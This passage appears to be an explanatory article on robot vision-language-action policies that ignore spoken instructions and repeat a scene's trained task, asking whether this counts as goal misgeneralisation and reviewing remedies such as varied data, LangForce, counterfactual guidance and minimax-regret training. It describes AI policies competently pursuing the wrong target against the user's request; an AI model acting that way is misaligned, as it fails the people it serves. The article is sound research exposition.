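An arm choosing at random among the six objects would go for the requested one about 17% of the time, so all of these policies did worse than chance. The requests were also unambiguous, so a robot that asks about unclear commands would have had no reason to ask. The four policies had succeeded in 98.2% to 100.0% of attempts on LIBERO-Object with their original instructions, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

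Two earlier benchmarks revealed the same kind of failure. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduced LIBERO-CF, which gives policies alternative instructions in LIBERO's existing scenes, and also reports the failures on real robots. LangGap, which Jiang and colleagues cite alongside it, also varies instructions within fixed scenes. Three groups have reported the effect, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one training run.

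LIBERO-Object is close to a worst case, though, because a policy can fit its training data while learning almost nothing about what the instruction means. The percentages would probably be lower for a policy trained on many tasks in every room.

### What the instruction still does

These policies don't ignore language completely. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the nouns in the instructions with random ones, or replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, and counted how often the policy still completed the original task. These are the results for π0.5:

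| Part of LIBERO | Original instruction | Random nouns | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |
| Goal (several tasks per scene) | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |

In the Goal scenes, where the image doesn't determine the task, an unrelated sentence ruins performance. In the other three parts, the nouns hardly affect performance, but the rest of the sentence does. π0.5 seems to need something that resembles a normal instruction to perform the scene's usual task, largely regardless of which objects the instruction names.

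Jiang and colleagues next checked whether the name of the new target gets lost inside the network. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the probes recovered the requested object almost perfectly, before and after the policies were fine-tuned on the test environments. This rules out one explanation, but it is less surprising than it sounds, because the probes read the numbers at the positions of the instruction's own words, where the object's name entered the network. Finding the name there doesn't show that it reaches the part that moves the arm.

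Some information from the instruction does reach the network. The researchers read out provisional actions from its intermediate layers and found that naming another visible object changed these actions more than naming an absent one. However, the size of the change doesn't show whether the actions shifted toward the newly named object, and the arm still mostly went to the old target.

They also estimated how much of the input to action generation comes from the instruction. For π0.5, the share was 25.6–27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. These shares are a weak guide to behaviour, since an unrelated sentence still cut π0.5's success rate on RoboTwin's standard scenes from 72.8% to 48.9%.

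Before fine-tuning, π0.5's representations of the instructions clustered by target object, but afterwards those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. One would expect this if training on one task per scene had taught the policy to rely on the scene, but Jiang and colleagues say that none of their internal measurements establishes a cause.

### Tasks that reverse the training data

A harder test is to instruct the robot to do the opposite of what it did in its training data. Physical Intelligence built two such tests for π0.7. The training data included clearing tables by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the first test was to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. The data also included moving food from a fridge to a microwave, and the second test was to move it from the microwave to the fridge. The company had not collected any recordings of this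 reversed task.

π0.5 and its successor π0.6 struggled with both tasks, while π0.7 got substantially further through them. On the fridge task, generated subgoal images were critical to its success. The engineers credit the image model's pretraining on large numbers of web images, which lets it draw the unusual result. There may be a second reason. In π0.7's training data a sentence is often predictable from the scene, but a picture of the near future always adds information about the next movement. A policy therefore has more reason to learn to follow the picture.

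After the same kind of coaching as in the air fryer task, π0.7 did about as well on the fridge task without a coach as with one.

These results show that a VLA can overcome a strong bias in its training data, but it's unclear which change was responsible, because π0.7 differs from its predecessors in its data, its labels and its prompt. The problem also remains. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The engineers also acknowledge that they can't rule out that such a large dataset contains a related movement under another label.

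### A goal or a habit?

An arm that ignores the instruction "pick up the barbecue sauce" and skilfully picks up the tomato sauce seems to fit the definition of goal misgeneralisation, because the demonstrations were correct and the movement is competent and has a clear target. But the arm might just be repeating the movement it learned for that scene, without pursuing a goal.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition addresses this. It asks which of two kinds of policy better explains a recorded trajectory τ:

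- p_agt(τ) is the probability of the trajectory if it comes from an agent that is pursuing some reward.
- p_dev(τ) is its probability if it comes from a device, meaning a policy that isn't optimising anything.

Goal misgeneralisation requires that a policy earn a low reward in the new environment and that its trajectories be, on average, more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a device that only reacts to inputs (p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)). In a small grid world where researchers could compute both probabilities, a policy that walked to the goal's old location was millions of times more probable as an agent than as a device. A policy that got stuck when it started from an unfamiliar square had only a 7% probability of being an agent. This calculation can't be done for a real robot because nobody can list all the rewards and devices it would need to cover.

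CoinRun generates new levels with unfamiliar obstacles, so the agent could not have reached the right-hand end by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases, which fits "go right" better than "go to the wall". In the target-replacement test, by contrast, only the sentence was new, so a policy that had memorised one movement for each scene would produce much the same results.

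Moving the original object would help separate the two explanations. If the arm followed the tomato sauce to a new place while the instruction named something else, it would be pursuing the tomato sauce. If it reached for the empty spot, it would be repeating a movement or heading for a location. A location can also be a goal, as in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, where a mouse that had always found the cheese in one corner learned to run to that corner, even in mazes it had never seen.

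LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO that Xu and colleagues used to test APT, comes close to this experiment. One of its tests swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction the same, so replaying a training movement fails. π0.5 succeeded in an average of 21% of attempts across the four parts of LIBERO, and π0 in none. Policies that can't reliably find the correct object once it has moved don't seem to have a robust goal of reaching it, which favours habit as the explanation. However, an unfamiliar layout can also make an arm clumsy, and we can't tell from a success rate where the arm went when it failed.

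Shah and colleagues' definition is easier to satisfy because it requires only behaviour consistent with a goal, not a goal inside the policy. The policy must also have been able to carry out the instruction. When π0.5 went for the requested object in LIBERO-Object, it completed the task in 88% of cases (11.5 out of 13.0), compared with 80% for the original object. On the real robot, it succeeded in 54% of cases for the requested object and 92% for the original. The few attempts at the requested object may have been the easy ones, but the policy seems to have had the skill, at least in simulation. It is fair to call the simulated case goal misgeneralisation in Shah and colleagues' sense. Nobody has shown goal misgeneralisation in Langosco and colleagues' stricter sense for these robots, and the LIBERO-PRO results are evidence against it.

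The distinction makes no difference to the person who asked for barbecue sauce, but it matters for what happens as policies improve. If someone rearranges the kitchen, a habit stops working, whereas a policy with a wrong goal would still reach the wrong object. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence because the policy can use all its skills to reach a bad outcome.

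### Recording several tasks in one scene

The most direct remedy is data that breaks the link between scene and task. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more randomisation improved it further. Ordinary variety doesn't have this effect. The original levels already differed in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

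A few exceptions aren't always enough. In the maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. When the cheese is always near the corner, running to the corner still nearly works, so the exceptions have to be cases in which the proxy clearly fails. Shah and colleagues found something similar with an agent that collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, it kept collecting shields when the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed this.

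For the desk, this means recording the arm as it shuts either drawer, lifts either mug and moves the stapler, all from the same starting scene. Relabeling the old recordings isn't enough, because the policy also has to learn the movements that go with the other instructions. CAST, a method for navigation robots that Jiang and colleagues mention, generates counterfactual pairs of instructions and actions for existing data. This is probably easier when the new action is a left turn instead of a right turn than when it is a new grasp.

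This remedy depends on someone noticing which features always occur together. Even six objects and two destinations make 12 combinations for each scene, and an engineer who varies the object may forget to vary the destination.

### Objectives that penalise ignoring the sentence

*LangForce* keeps the data and changes the training objective. It adds a term that compares the probability of an action with and without the instruction:

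log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v)

If the demonstrated action has a probability of 0.9 either way, the term is zero. If it has a probability of 0.9 with the sentence and 0.45 without, the term is log 2, or about 0.69. The policy can therefore earn credit only for actions that the image alone doesn't predict. By Bayes' rule, the same quantity equals

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

which measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction once the action is known. The training program uses this second form, since a language model can estimate the probability of a sentence directly. It obtains the version without language by placing 64 special tokens before the instruction in the input, where the network can't yet look at the words. At run time only the version with language operates, so the robot is no slower.

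On SimplerEnv, this raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%, averaged over four tasks with 480 trials. But the earlier bound also applies to this objective. If every scene in the data has exactly one instruction, p(ℓ | v) and p(ℓ | a, v) are both 1 for every recorded action, so the term is zero whatever the policy does. In practice, a network's estimates never reach exactly 1, and it has already learned something about the words in pretraining, but the objective can still only amplify information that the data or the pretraining contains.

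LIBERO-PRO has one test that swaps objects and another in which the instruction names a different object in the same scene. The table gives the average success rate across the four parts of LIBERO.

| Policy | Objects swapped, same instruction | Different object named |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| *LangForce* | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 20% | 18% |
| APT, with its vision-language model also trained | 27% | 28% |

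*LangForce* responded to changed instructions far better than π0.5 but did worse when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relies too heavily on the words and suppresses the visual information it needs to adapt to a new layout. The first stage of APT deliberately teaches the policy to predict actions from images without text, which *LangForce* penalises, yet the best version of APT did better than *LangForce* on both tests. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the action network having learned coherent movement skills before the second stage adds language. Even the best policy, however, failed in more than 70% of attempts.

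*When Vision Overrides Language* proposes a run-time correction called Counterfactual Action Guidance. It runs two branches, one of which acts as a vision-only policy, and uses the difference between them to strengthen the effect of the instruction, similar to how π0.7 amplifies its speed and quality labels. The method reduced wrong-target failures in simulation and on real robots, and it can be added to an existing policy. However, it takes extra computation, one version needs a separately trained vision-only model, and it can't supply a skill the policy never learned.

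### Training against the worst case

The last remedy changes which situations the policy practises. Suppose the instruction asks for the scene's usual task at 990 of 1,000 simulated desks and for something else at the other 10. The reward is 1 for following the instruction and 0 otherwise. A policy that always performs the usual task scores 0.99 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can end with this policy. If 80% of real requests are for something other than the usual task, the policy will succeed only 20% of the time.

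*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Let α be the share of training situations in which pursuing the proxy goal can lose more than C in true reward, β the share of such situations after deployment, and ε the shortfall that training tolerates. If α ≤ ε, some policy passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short of the best possible reward by more than βC in deployment. The theorem shows only that training may produce such a policy.

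They propose minimising regret, G (the shortfall from the best achievable reward), in the worst mixture of situations Λ that an adversary can choose:

minimise over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

If the policy always performs the usual task, the adversary would pick only the 10 unusual desks, where the policy's regret is 1 instead of 0.01. The policy therefore has to learn to follow the instruction. A second theorem states that any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever the mix of situations there. Regret works better here than low reward alone because an adversary looking for low rewards might choose desks where every drawer is locked, and the policy would learn nothing from them. Regret is zero on those desks, so an adversary looking for high regret would avoid them.

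In grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomly sampled situations led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing methods that approximate minimax regret were more robust, and the more advanced ones did better, but they sometimes misgeneralised too because they didn't always find the policy the theory describes. Unlike collecting exceptions by hand, these methods don't require anyone to know the proxy in advance.

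The guarantee has two assumptions that are hard to meet with robots. First, the adversary must be able to create the situations that matter. In practice this requires a simulator, although changing the instruction would often be enough for the target-replacement problem. Second, the reward must be reliable in those situations. If the reward came from Robometer, opening the wrong drawer would score almost as well as opening the right one. The measured regret would then be almost zero, and the adversary would gain little from choosing those scenes.
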